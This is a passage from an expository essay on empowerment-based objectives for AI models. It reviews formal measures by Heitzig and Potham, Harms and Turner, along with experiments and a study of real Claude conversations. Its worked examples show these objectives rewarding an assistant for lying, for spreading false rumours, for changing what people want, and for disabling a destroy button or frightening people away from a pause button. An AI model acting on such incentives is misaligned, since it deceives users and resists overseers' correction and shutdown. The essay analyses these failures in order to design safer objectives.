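People's mistakes lower goal-based power but not capacity. An assistant that maximizes goal-based power therefore has reasons to help people choose well, and some of these are also reasons to be honest.

Suppose the person in the corridor is Boltzmann-rational, meaning they are more likely to choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. The right room is worth 1 to them and any other room is worth 0. Here β measures the person's rationality. If β is 2, they pick the right door about 71 per cent of the time and their power is 1.02 bits. If β is 4, they pick it 95 per cent of the time and their power is 1.85 bits. An assistant that raised β from 2 to 4 by helping them think more clearly would gain 0.83 bits, and one that tired or confused them would lower its score. Heitzig and Potham wanted this effect, so they let the person's rationality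 depend on the situation, which gives the assistant a reason to seek situations in which people reason better.

People also make more mistakes when they have more options. If the assistant can choose how many options to offer, each leading to a different goal, Heitzig and Potham prove that the person's power is greatest with about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. For β = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. The person's power is 1.09 bits with six options but only 0.65 with twenty, because they pick the wrong one more often. Capacity would rise from 2.58 bits to 4.32, so an assistant that maximized capacity would offer all twenty.

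Shortening a menu can be considerate, but it also steers the person's choice. The official who briefed the minister selectively could have defended himself on similar grounds, by saying that ministers are busy. In the menu example every option counts equally, so the assistant has a reason to leave out fourteen of the twenty but no reason to make sure the remaining six include the one the person wants.

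A further proposition concerns commands. Suppose a person wants either A or B and makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. Each answer takes one step, and each step multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the assistant obeys at once, C for each goal is 0.89 and the person's power is 0.67 bits. If it asks for confirmation once, C rises to 0.96 and power to 0.89 bits. Asking a second time would catch a few more mistakes, but the delay would reduce power by more than the corrections would raise it. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment could gain by asking just to unsettle the person, but one that maximizes this measure of power gains only as long as the question makes the result more likely to match what the person wants.

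Heitzig and Potham give a second reason for asking, which is that a delay before an irreversible action lets the person keep the power to decide for longer. They expect the assistant to obey eventually, since otherwise the person couldn't attain the goal at all. But this reason applies even to a person who has made up their mind and never makes mistakes.

The assistant would also make binding commitments about what it will do, for example by labelling its buttons correctly, because people can plan better when they know how it will respond. The 2025 version encourages this by modelling people as expecting the worst action that the assistant hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to create that incentive, not because it is realistic. In 2026 they prove a similar result for a perfectly rational person who is merely unsure what the assistant will do. If the assistant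 removes the uncertainty by promising to follow the plan it would have followed anyway, such a person is at least as able to attain their goals as before.

Heitzig and Potham also analyse an assistant with a pause button and a destroy button. For most settings of the model, the assistant leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they destroyed it. It may disable the pause button too if it expects people to press it often or if they depend on it heavily. The model treats the chance that someone presses a button as fixed. An assistant that could talk might be able to lower that chance. Instead of disconnecting the button, it might then tell people an alarming story about what happens when they press it.

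More generally, Heitzig and Potham expect the assistant to give people useful information, teach them skills and help them settle conflicts fairly. They describe this as an intuition and haven't proved it. Their expectation is plausible wherever knowing the truth helps people get what they want.

### Falsehoods that help

A false belief is sometimes more useful than a true one. Suppose someone always confuses left and right, and the room they want is on the right. Telling them it's on the left gets them there. Their C for that room is 1 after the lie and 0 after the truth, so the assistant scores better by lying. A considerate friend might do the same, but would probably try to clear up the confusion first. The measure would also reward clearing it up if that raised the person's chances in later situations, but it has no separate term for whether a belief is true.

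Heitzig and Potham describe a more serious version of this problem involving several people. The assistant might give them false beliefs about one another if true beliefs would leave them less able to attain their goals. Suppose two farmers share a well, and each will save water only if they expect the other to. Each correctly expects the other to waste it. An assistant could tell each farmer that the other has decided to save water. Both would then save it, the well would last, and they could both do more for years to come.

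Heitzig and Potham write that it isn't clear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's total power. Cannell defended persuasion similarly. The example of the teacher who manipulated a student into a useful class counts against both defences. The farmers' case counts as both trickery and hidden influence, even if it turns out well.

Total power also allows trade-offs between people. The 2026 measure gives the most weight to those with the least power. On its mildest whole-number setting for inequality (ξ = 1), no gain to one other person who also has 1 bit can outweigh taking away someone's last bit. But gains to two such people could outweigh it if each went from 1 bit to more than 2. An assistant could therefore have a reason to deceive one person to benefit two others.

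Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty to discourage lies about how other people will behave. The assistant would lose score in proportion to the divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the assistant's own model predicts. According to the 2026 paper, the penalty would also give the assistant a reason to share its predictions with people, because that would reduce the divergence.

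This is a sensible addition, but it wouldn't necessarily protect the farmers. If the assistant falsely tells each farmer that the other will save water, both believe it and save water, which makes their beliefs true. The divergence is then zero, even though the assistant's statements were false when it made them. The penalty works better when the belief stays false. Suppose a third farmer is certain to waste water and the assistant tells the other two that he won't. Their belief will still differ from the model's prediction, so the assistant is penalized for the lie. Whether it lies anyway depends on how heavily the designer weights the penalty.

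The proposed penalty applies only to false beliefs about how other people will behave, so it doesn't cover false beliefs about doors, prices or medicines. A designer could extend it to all beliefs, but the assistant would then need a model of everything each person believes. No penalty on false beliefs would prevent an assistant from changing someone's goal without deceiving them.

### The settled post and the false rumour

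An assistant that adds up capacity over time gains by talking a person out of the settled post. Goal-based power removes part of that motive, because the assistant predicts what the person will do by averaging over all their possible goals, whichever one they have. Persuading them to want something else doesn't change the prediction, so the assistant gains nothing by it.

The assistant can still gain by lying. The example has nine possible goals: the settled post and the eight jobs that the open position can lead to. If the assistant doesn't interfere, the person can attain any of them, so their power at the first moment is log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. At the second moment, their power is 3 bits if they took the open position and zero if they took the post.

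Suppose the assistant spreads a rumour that the employer offering the post is about to go bankrupt, and everyone who wanted the post takes the open position instead. At the first moment, power falls to log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because the rumour cuts the link between goal and act, so somebody who wants the post no longer gets it. At the second moment, however, power is certain to be 3 bits.

To combine the two moments, Heitzig and Potham add up 2^(−power) and take minus the logarithm of the total, which gives the most weight to moments when people have little power. With the formula's other parameters set to 1 and both moments counting equally, the calculation is:

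- Without the rumour: 1/9 + (8/9 × 1/8 + 1/9 × 1) = 1/3, which gives a long-term score of 1.58 bits.
- With the rumour: 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which gives 2 bits.

The assistant gains 0.42 bits by spreading the rumour. It would gain as long as the second moment counted for more than a seventh as much as the first. The measure penalizes the deception, but the penalty is smaller than the reward for keeping the person's options open.

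### Giving likely goals more weight

A designer could reduce the dilution problem by giving more weight to the goals a person is likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible extension in which the assistant starts out ignorant of the person's goals, learns about them from experience, and replaces the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. Adjusting how fast the assistant learns would produce something between an assistant that only empowers people and one that serves their particular wishes.

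If the goals' weights add up to 1, a person who is certain to attain every goal scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If the assistant prevents the person from attaining a goal with a weight of 0.9, the score falls to log₂ 0.1, or about −3.3 bits. This penalty is a strong deterrent, and it stays the same even if the list contains a thousand other goals.

But the score now depends on what the person wants, so the assistant can raise it by changing what the person wants. Suppose room 4 is locked, and the assistant is 90 per cent sure that the person wants to go there, with the remaining 10 per cent divided equally among the other three rooms. The score is about −3.3 bits. Unlocking the door would raise it to zero. Persuading the person to want room 3 instead would swap the weights of rooms 3 and 4 and raise the score to about −0.05. If the lock is hard to open, the assistant will prefer to change the person's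 mind. Carroll and colleagues found the same incentive in assistants that serve people's preferences.

### Alice and her servants

In 2024, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed a different measure and kept people's actual values out of it for a related reason. He was trying to define corrigibility, roughly an AI system's willingness to let its principal correct it. He thought a corrigible system should empower its principal, and that manipulation was in some sense the opposite of empowerment.

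Harms gives each person a value function, which assigns a number to every outcome. He measures a person's power as how much better the outcome is, by their own values, when they act on those values than when they act on other values drawn at random. In both cases, any outward signs of what they want, such as their body language, reflect the random values, so their real values can affect the outcome only through what they do.

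His example is a queen called Alice, whose servants bring her food. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. The servants are incompetent and bring what she ordered only 70 per cent of the time, and each of the other two dishes 15 per cent. Pizza therefore arrives 64.5 per cent of the time and each of the others 17.75 per cent, for an average value of 44.5. If she ordered according to random values, each dish would be equally likely to arrive, and the average would be 13.3. Alice's power is the difference between the two averages, about 31.

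If the servants always bring what she orders, the average value rises to 70 and her power to just under 57 (Harms rounds it down to 56). In a third version, the servants read Alice's body language and bring her favourite dish no matter what she orders. She eats pizza every day, but her power is zero, because nothing depends on her orders. By this standard, an assistant that guesses what people want and delivers it without waiting for them to act doesn't empower them at all.

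A reader asked Harms why an AI wouldn't manipulate what Alice does while leaving her values alone. For example, the AI might tell her to always order pizza if that were the easiest dish to provide. Harms replied that if Alice orders pizza regardless of her values, changing her values wouldn't change the result, so her power is zero even if she likes pizza. If the AI forces only half of her orders, her power is half of what it would have been. So Harms's measure, like that of Heitzig and Potham, penalizes breaking the link between people's goals and their actions.

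In 2025, Harms reported a serious fault in his own formula. When Alice's order matches her body language, as it normally would, the outcome counts only in the part that the formula subtracts. An AI could raise the score by obeying orders that clash with her body language and serving her something revolting when they match. On a larger scale, it would have a reason to make the world terrible by the standards of most possible values. Harms now recommends discarding the formula. His answer about the pizza still explains why forced orders leave someone powerless, but an AI that maximized his measure would be dangerous for other reasons.

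Harms also had to decide where the random values come from. He could have drawn them from the values people are actually likely to have, but then the AI could raise the score by altering those values. If everyone were certain to have Alice's values, the random values would always match her own, the two situations would be identical, and her power would be zero even with perfect servants. More varied values would raise her power, so the AI would have a reason to make people's values more random, much as an assistant that maximizes effective empowerment has a reason to make people indecisive. If the servants tended to bring the opposite of what she ordered, her power would be negative, and the AI would instead have a reason to make values more uniform.

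Harms avoided both incentives by fixing the distribution over value functions in advance. It gives more weight to simpler functions and stays the same even if people's real values change. He calls the choice of simplicity somewhat arbitrary, but the distribution serves this purpose because the AI can't affect it.

Fixing the distribution removes the direct reward for changing people's values but adds no penalty for doing so. Harms defines empowerment as the increase in a person's expected power compared with what it would be if the AI did nothing, and he writes that an AI with only this goal would have "no aversion to brainwashing". It would reshape people's values entirely if that increased their power. For example, if the AI made a queen who is happy with incompetent servants more ambitious, she might dismiss them and train better ones, and her orders would then have more effect. Harms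 therefore multiplies empowerment by a second factor, which falls as people's values move away from what they would have been without the AI's influence.

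## What have tests of empowering assistants measured?

The arguments about these objectives have so far rested on formulas and small worked examples. Several groups have also built assistants that maximize some version of empowerment and tested them on clearing blocks, landing a spacecraft, cooking and writing code. Two of the tests used real people, and the rest used simulated ones.

### Blocks and a spacecraft

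Du and colleagues first tested an empowerment assistant on a grid, where a simulated person headed for a goal square. The assistant could slide heavy blocks out of the way but couldn't see the goal. In the harder version, the person began in the centre with a block on each side. Over 100 trials, the empowerment assistant always got the person to the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. When another assistant inferred the goal from a list of two that included the real one, the person also always reached it, in only 2.6 steps. That assistant's success rate fell to 55 per cent when the real goal wasn't on the list, and to 50 per cent when it had to consider every square on the grid.

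In the second test, twenty people played Lunar Lander, a Moon-landing game, with a co-pilot program that received their inputs and could replace them with its own. The co-pilot's reward depended on landing between two flags, but it didn't receive their positions, so it had to rely on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs. Each person played 50 rounds with this co-pilot and 50 with one whose reward included a small bonus for empowerment. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of rounds without the bonus and 33 per cent with it.

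This is good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that they were in charge. When Du and colleagues paired the empowerment co-pilot with a simulated pilot that never touched the controls, the craft still landed properly in 9.7 per cent of rounds, so a successful landing can happen without any input from the player.

The survey answers are mixed too. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated their control over the craft at 4.7 with the empowerment co-pilot and 3.6 with the co-pilot that lacked the bonus, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. Asked whether the co-pilot often overrode useful controls, they gave the empowerment co-pilot 4.5 and the other 5.35, both on the agreeing side of the scale. Comments suggested that the empowerment co-pilot steadied the craft but somewhat reduced the player's control of the side thrusters.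 Whenever a co-pilot replaces an input, what happens next no longer depends on what the player wanted at that moment.

### Following the cook

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues made the block task harder and added a cooking game, using only simulated people. With two blocks, their assistant, which maximizes effective empowerment, learned more slowly than the earlier assistant but ended up about as good. With more blocks, it did much better than the earlier assistant, which did worse than one that moved at random.

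The cooking game was Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and score by preparing dishes. A program trained to imitate recorded play stood in for the person. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 with the effective-empowerment assistant, 69 with a random one, 39 with one that inferred the cook's reward and 5 with one that used the earlier empowerment method. The effective-empowerment assistant beat the random one by fewer points in the other two kitchens, 72 to 59 and 8.4 to 6.0. Because the random assistant also beat the other two in the cramped kitchen, outscoring them there is a modest result and less informative than outscoring the random assistant.

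In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion into an empty pot and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that following the cook's lead gives the cook's actions more impact, which raises the assistant's score. Nobody programmed the assistant to defer to the cook. But this cook only repeats copied habits, so the experiment can't show whether the assistant helped with something the cook wanted.

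### Where the coding assistant stops

Only one of these assistants produces text. Ellis and colleagues trained it to write boilerplate code and leave real decisions to the programmer. Whether it stops before a real decision depends on how its training rule limits the surprise in a suggestion.

The rule multiplies the language model's probabilities for successive tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and ends the suggestion just before the product falls below a cutoff. The model's input includes the code so far but not the problem the program is supposed to solve, so code counts as predictable only if a reader could have guessed it from the preceding code alone.

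Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93, because the line could hardly end any other way. The fifth has a probability of 0.4, because it names the method the programmer has chosen. The probabilities multiply to 0.84 over four tokens and 0.34 over five. Ellis and colleagues used a cutoff of about 0.80 in their simulations, so this example would train the assistant to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

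The rule is less reliable when most people would choose the same thing. Suppose 85 per cent of programmers would sort a certain list in ascending order and the rest in descending order. This is a real decision, with about 0.61 bits of uncertainty. But the rule ignores that uncertainty and uses only the probability of what the programmer in the training text wrote. If that programmer chose ascending order, the probability is 0.85, which is above the cutoff, so the assistant learns to write the sort itself. It learns to stop only from the few programs that use descending order. In use, it will probably offer ascending order to everyone.

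The version that real programmers tried had a much looser cutoff of 1/16, which Ellis and colleagues chose because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. In the example with five tokens, this assistant would write past the choice of method. It could also write past a second choice with a probability of 0.4, and would stop only at a third such choice. A cutoff of 1/16 allows 4 bits of surprise in each suggestion, as much as two successive choices among the four doors in the corridor.

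### What the programmers did with it

Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 programming-contest problems, with a language model playing the programmer. With Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6 per cent of the problems. The best alternative, which was trained to continue the code for a fixed 20 tokens, solved 7.0 per cent. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192 per cent over this kind of alternative, but that looks like a mistake. Across the six pairings of assistant and simulated programmer in the paper's tables, the improvement over the 20-token version ranges from 31 to 191 per cent and averages about 107 per cent.

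Eighteen people took part in the user study. Each had one of two small Python problems, such as tracking a player who walks across a grid with lava in it. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was the empowerment assistant, and the other was the same Llama model without the training, limited to 20 tokens at a time.

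Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. They accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted an average of 9.6 characters per accepted suggestion, compared with 12.9. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333. But its suggestions were about half as long, which may explain much of the difference in deletions. Relative to the average length of a suggestion, people deleted more of the empowerment assistant's text (22 per cent against 16), though this comparison is rough because the suggestions they accepted may have been longer or shorter than average.

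These results show that people liked an assistant that offered less, but not whether it influenced their decisions. Participants turned down nearly 92 per cent of its suggestions, so they were hardly letting it take over the programming. But someone who accepts a suggestion may also accept a choice inside it that they hadn't thought about. Like the employer's pension form, the assistant makes the common choice the easy one, and anyone who wants something else has to notice and object.

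If the assistant were quietly making choices for people, programs written with its help would resemble each other and the language model's guesses more than programs written without it would. Ellis and colleagues didn't report this comparison. Their participants had spent 25 minutes on the problem before they saw either assistant, so many had probably settled on an approach. A better test would give some people the problem and the assistant at the same time, give others the problem alone, and compare their programs. Until somebody does this, the most reasonable guess is that the assistant leaves people free to make the choices they care about and nudges them towards the usual answer on the rest.

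### A second person on the grid

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) reported in *When Empowerment Disempowers* that an assistant maximizing one simulated person's empowerment can significantly reduce another's. Their revised paper, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison with goal inference.

In the main experiment, a user and a bystander share a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. Each takes the shortest path to a goal square, and when they reach it, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant's reward depends only on the user. Yang and colleagues compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would be if the assistant moved at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower, in 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

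| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts any loss, and the layouts put boxes around the user at the start, so the percentages don't show how often this would happen elsewhere. The comparison between the columns is more useful. Empowerment did clearly better than goal inference when the assistant could move any box, and better still when it could also freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise and freezes the bystander to remove it. The empowerment assistant already assumes that the bystander will move at random, so it has less reason to freeze them.

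The empowerment assistant still harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the round. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never had a goal there and so gained nothing from having the corner opened.

Yang and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, adding the bystander's empowerment to the score, on 110 layouts in which people had to collect a key before they could enter a goal. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The new assistant increased it in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user collected significantly less reward. If everyone's empowerment were weighted equally, a user with ten bystanders would get one eleventh of the weight.

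Yang and colleagues define empowerment using people's actual policies, as effective empowerment does, but their program estimates it by giving each possible first move an equal chance and having everyone move at random afterwards. The score for a given position therefore doesn't depend on what the person tends to do, so the assistant would have no direct reason either to make people indecisive or to leave their choices alone. An assistant that could talk might persuade the bystander to stay out of the way, and doing so wouldn't lower the user's score.

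### Could the assistant change what anyone wanted?

In every one of these experiments, the person's goal came from somewhere the assistant couldn't reach.

| Test | Where the person's goal came from | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Block grids | A square in the simulation | Move blocks |
| Lunar Lander | Flags placed by the game | Replace the player's inputs |
| Overcooked | Habits copied from recorded play | Move ingredients and dishes |
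| Coding | A set problem with test cases | Suggest text |
| Grid with a bystander | Randomly placed squares | Move boxes, and in one version freeze the bystander |

None of these tests let the assistant change what people wanted, so the worry that an empowerment maximizer would be indifferent to manipulation, or would gain by it, is untested. For the same reason, a success rate of 100 per cent on a block grid doesn't count against that worry, which rests on the mathematics of the objectives and on evidence about other kinds of training.

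Two of the tests come a little closer than the others, though neither measured whether the assistant changed anyone's mind. Myers and colleagues mention a setting in which the simulated person keeps learning alongside the assistant, so the assistant could affect what that person does, though the goal square on the grid would stay in place. In the coding study, participants decided how to solve their problem, and the assistant could influence those decisions.

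A direct test would need an assistant that talks and people whose goals can change. Williams and colleagues already had language models play users whom an assistant could talk into harmful plans. A researcher could keep a similar set-up, replace the thumbs up with an estimate of the user's empowerment, and offer each user something like the settled post. The assistant might learn to talk users out of accepting it, and might use false rumours when those worked better than facts. The researcher could also vary the score to test whether measuring capacity only once removes the motive to manipulate, as the calculation predicts.

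Estimating empowerment in a conversation would be difficult. On a small grid, a program can simulate thousands of moves and record where they end. It's much harder to list what someone could do with the next ten years after turning down a job. A designer would probably have to use another language model for the estimate, and the assistant might then learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

### What happens in real conversations

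Assistants with objectives other than empowerment already talk to millions of people about their lives. Sharma and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the same risks of distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions as in the rated conversations.

Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them without their noticing into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment for them that doesn't express their view. Sharma and colleagues stress that their definition concerns outcomes, not capacities. Someone who sends the misleading comment has lost something under this definition, even though they could have written a better one. A measure of capacity would show no loss,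 so the study uses "empowerment" for almost exactly what capacity measures leave out.

The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. It arose mainly because the assistant agreed too readily with what users already believed, including elaborate stories about being watched or persecuted. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 per cent of those about software. This limits what we can learn from the coding study, which tested an empowering assistant in an area where chatbots seem to pose the least risk of this kind.

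These figures measure potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Both are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking advice may never tell the assistant. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have done better by asking a friend.

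In one recurring pattern, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages, sometimes more than 100 times in a conversation, and accepted them with little or no change. The assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions about how many hours to wait. This wouldn't lower capacity, but it might lower effective empowerment, because someone who sends whatever the assistant writes has become predictable. An assistant that maximized effective empowerment might therefore have a reason to hold back. Under the coding assistant's rule, it would write the predictable parts and leave the rest to the user. But a language model may well be able to predict "I miss you", so the assistant would write it, even though it matters a good deal who decides to say it.

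The study shows that conversation gives an assistant influence over personal decisions, and that some users invite that influence. Anthropic didn't train Claude to maximize empowerment, so the study can't show what an assistant trained that way would do. A different training objective would change the assistant's reasons for using its influence, but people would still ask it for personal advice, such as what to say to their partners.

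The study provides the least evidence about changes in what people want. Sharma and colleagues found no conversations in which an assistant had demonstrably distorted someone's value judgments. They caution that a lack of visible signs doesn't mean it never happened. Their method would have trouble finding it, because someone whose values had changed as completely as Beth's would have no regrets to express. To detect a change like hers, researchers would have to ask people what they value before they start using an assistant and again months later, and compare their answers with those of people who didn't use one.

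## Can protection of a person's values be built into the objective?

Several proposals change the objective so that an assistant would score lower, or at least no higher, for altering what someone wants. They stop some manipulation that capacity measures don't account for. But they all depend on knowing how the person's values would otherwise have developed, and nobody has found a good general way to determine that.

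### A price on changing someone's mind

Max Harms's measure of power gave an AI no reason to avoid brainwashing. That is a serious gap in the kind of system he has in mind. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose building AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people, called principals, to guide, correct and control them. A model like that has no other objective to protect whatever its definition of empowerment leaves out. So Harms multiplied empowerment by a second factor:

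Score = empowerment × similarity

Empowerment here is how much more power the person can expect to have than if the assistant did nothing. Similarity compares the values the person is likely to hold under the assistant's policy with those they would likely hold if it did nothing. It is 1 if the two probability distributions over values are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. One formula Harms suggests amounts to 2^(−D), where D is the divergence between the distributions in bits, so each bit of divergence halves the score.

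Queen Alice's power rises by 25.5 points if her servants learn to bring what she orders. Suppose that making her more ambitious would raise it by 40 points but shift her values by one bit. An assistant that cared only about empowerment would make her ambitious. The similarity factor halves that plan's score to 20, so the assistant trains the servants instead. But if ambition would raise her power by 60 points, the plan would score 30 and the assistant would brainwash her. Harms chose to multiply because he couldn't say how much change in a person's values a unit of empowerment was worth. Multiplying still sets a rate, because the assistant will accept one bit of change whenever that more than doubles the empowerment.

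He also wrote down a definition of manipulation:

Manipulation = (1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1

The loss of power is zero if the person ends up with at least as much power as they would have had without the assistant. If Beth's treatment leaves her power unchanged and shifts her values by one bit, its manipulation score is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. Unlike goal-based power, this formula detects a changed goal, but it also detects things that aren't manipulation. Locking someone in a cellar reduces their power, so it gets a positive score even if their goals stay the same.

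Harms first considered a flat penalty of 200 points for any manipulation. But almost everything an assistant does has some small chance of changing someone's values, so the assistant would have incurred the penalty at once.

### If the assistant had done nothing

Harms saw that the similarity factor discourages good influences as well as bad ones. Talking with someone about the history of philosophy may change what they care about in ways they would welcome on reflection. If the conversation shifts their values by 0.2 bits, the score falls by 13 per cent, so the assistant will avoid the subject unless the conversation adds enough power to make up for the loss.

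A reader of his essay pointed out a worse problem. Suppose a cult has a 90 per cent chance of converting Alice if the assistant does nothing, and a 10 per cent chance if the assistant helps her resist. Helping her shifts her likely values by about 2.5 bits from what they would be if the assistant did nothing, so the score is multiplied by 0.17. Harms agreed, and added that the assistant also couldn't provide general tools, such as a fortress, that Alice might use to keep the cult away. In the extreme case, the assistant might convert her itself, on behalf of people who would have converted her if it weren't there.

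The factor can also reward undoing what someone has learned. If conversations with the assistant have led Alice to care more about animals, her values no longer match the ones she would have had without it, so the assistant could raise its score by talking her out of her new concern.

Over a long period, it becomes hard to define what doing nothing means. Harms imagines that the people in charge of an idle AI would switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed their values, the original AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

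As a tentative remedy, he suggests comparing over a very short time. Suppose the assistant has a tiny chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The designer asks what Alice would value if the assistant froze now, rather than if it had never acted. Building her a fortress at her request would then incur almost no penalty, because one minute of inactivity would hardly affect what she wants.

This solves the problem of the cult but lets the assistant manipulate people slowly with little loss of score. Suppose it wants to raise the chance that Alice holds some view from 10 to 90 per cent. Doing so in one step multiplies the score for that step by 0.17. If it instead moves her ten percentage points at a time, and each step is compared with Alice as the assistant has already influenced her, no step's score falls by more than about 4 per cent.

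In 2025, Harms published a follow-up essay reporting the fault in his measure of power, and added a warning to the original that its formalism was "critically flawed". The similarity factor doesn't fix that fault, because an assistant can serve Alice revolting food without changing her tastes. Harms considered deleting the part of the formula that causes the fault. But then, if Alice's orders were unclear, the assistant would do whatever suited most possible values, which might mean gathering power for itself until she made herself clear.

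He still thinks corrigibility is a good target, but he has become more pessimistic about reaching it by trial and error. He compares the problem to fixing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can tinker until the noise stops, but has to run the engine to find out whether the fault is gone. With a very capable AI, a failed trial might be irreversible.

### Four kinds of people

Another way to protect values is to start measuring before the assistant has had a chance to influence them. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, formalized a measure in 2020 that a designer could adapt for this. Turner was interested in how far a person can change an AI's policy. His measure is

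the maximum of I(the person's policy now; the AI's policy later)

over all ways of choosing the person's policy. This is a channel capacity, like the 2005 version of empowerment, but the channel starts at the person's whole disposition to act instead of at their actions. Suppose somebody can install any of four new policies in an AI. That gives them 2 bits of influence over it. If the AI manipulates them in a way that makes half of their attempts fail and leave its old policy in place, their influence falls to 1 bit.

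The same idea works in the corridor with four doors. Suppose the channel runs from the person's disposition before the assistant speaks to the room they end up in. There are four kinds of people, and each kind wants a different room. If the assistant leaves them alone, the room a person reaches identifies their kind, so the score is 2 bits. If the assistant steers everyone to door 3, the room gives no information about the person, so the score is 0.

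The result is the same whether the assistant wore people down or gave them all a real longing for room 3, so the measure, unlike goal-based power, penalizes changing the goal. It also avoids the main fault of effective empowerment, because it takes the maximum over all kinds of people, so someone with settled habits scores as well as someone who can't decide.

But the score is also 0 if the other three rooms are on fire and the assistant truthfully says so, because all four kinds of people then go to room 3. Turner answers this sort of case with an example in which a person and an AI are deciding whether a room should be red or blue. The AI's persuasion overrides a half-hearted attempt to paint the room, but not a determined one. Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the person could have adopted a policy of ignoring it. Likewise, the maximum in the corridor could include a firefighter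 who walks into a burning room whatever anybody says. The warning then leaves the score at 2 bits, but an influence that nobody could resist would still reduce it to 0.

This answer allows the warning by allowing every influence that a sufficiently stubborn person could resist. Janice's father made her feel so guilty that she cancelled her trip to New York. Someone less prone to guilt would have gone, so the channel from dispositions to destinations still carries 1 bit. Most everyday manipulation can be resisted in this sense.

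Whichever dispositions are chosen, the objective can still reward manipulation. Suppose the assistant sends people who want room 1 to room 2, those who want room 2 to room 3, those who want room 3 to room 4, and those who want room 4 to room 1. The room each person enters still reveals which room they wanted, so the score is 2 bits, the highest possible. Yet the assistant has manipulated everyone, and nobody got what they wanted. As with the swapped signs, mutual information measures whether people's wants affect the results, but not whether the results match those wants.

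Turner noticed the equivalent fault in his own measure. It gives the highest score to an AI that does the opposite of whatever people tell it, and a high score to one that kills a person just before changing its policy as that person instructed. He presented the measure as a useful quantity to know, but said it would not be safe for a clever AI to maximize.

### No worse off than with it switched off

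Turner's idea of non-obstruction does compare results with wants. It takes a set of goals that a person might have, and requires that, for every goal P in the set,

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off)

Here V(P, on) is how well things would turn out, judged by goal P, for a person with that goal if the assistant were switched on, and V(P, off) is the same with it switched off. Sending everybody to the next door along breaks this condition for all four goals. Steering everyone to door 3 breaks it for three of them, because only people who already wanted room 3 do as well as before. Turner gives the example of someone who asks an AI for help choosing shoes. If they would end up with blue shoes whatever their taste, the AI is probably manipulating them, and for most tastes they might have had, it has kept them from getting the shoes they would have wanted.

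Non-obstruction is just as strict when the list of goals is long. Frustrating one goal in 1,000 hardly affects goal-based power, but it still violates non-obstruction. The condition also rules out the false rumour about the settled post, because someone who wanted the post would have got it with the assistant switched off.

Whether it protects people's values depends on how a changed person enters the comparison. Turner uses a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns the policy of a person who has it. Suppose Beth's goal is a life with plenty in it besides philosophy, and count the dean's psychologists as the assistant. With them switched off, she leads that life. With them switched on, there are two ways to work out what happens:

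- If pol describes what a person who *starts* with Beth's goal would really do, it must include the effect of the treatment. She then spends all day at her desk. Judged by the goal she started with, this is much worse than before, so the treatment is obstructive.
- If pol describes a person who keeps pursuing the goal whatever anybody does to her, the calculation has Beth living as she always did. Nothing gets worse, so the treatment passes.

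Heitzig and Potham's measure is calculated as if people keep their goals, so it includes no penalty for changing someone's goal. Turner counts manipulative AIs as obstructive because they trick people into policies that produce bad results. His argument therefore requires pol, his function from goals to policies, to describe what people would really do.

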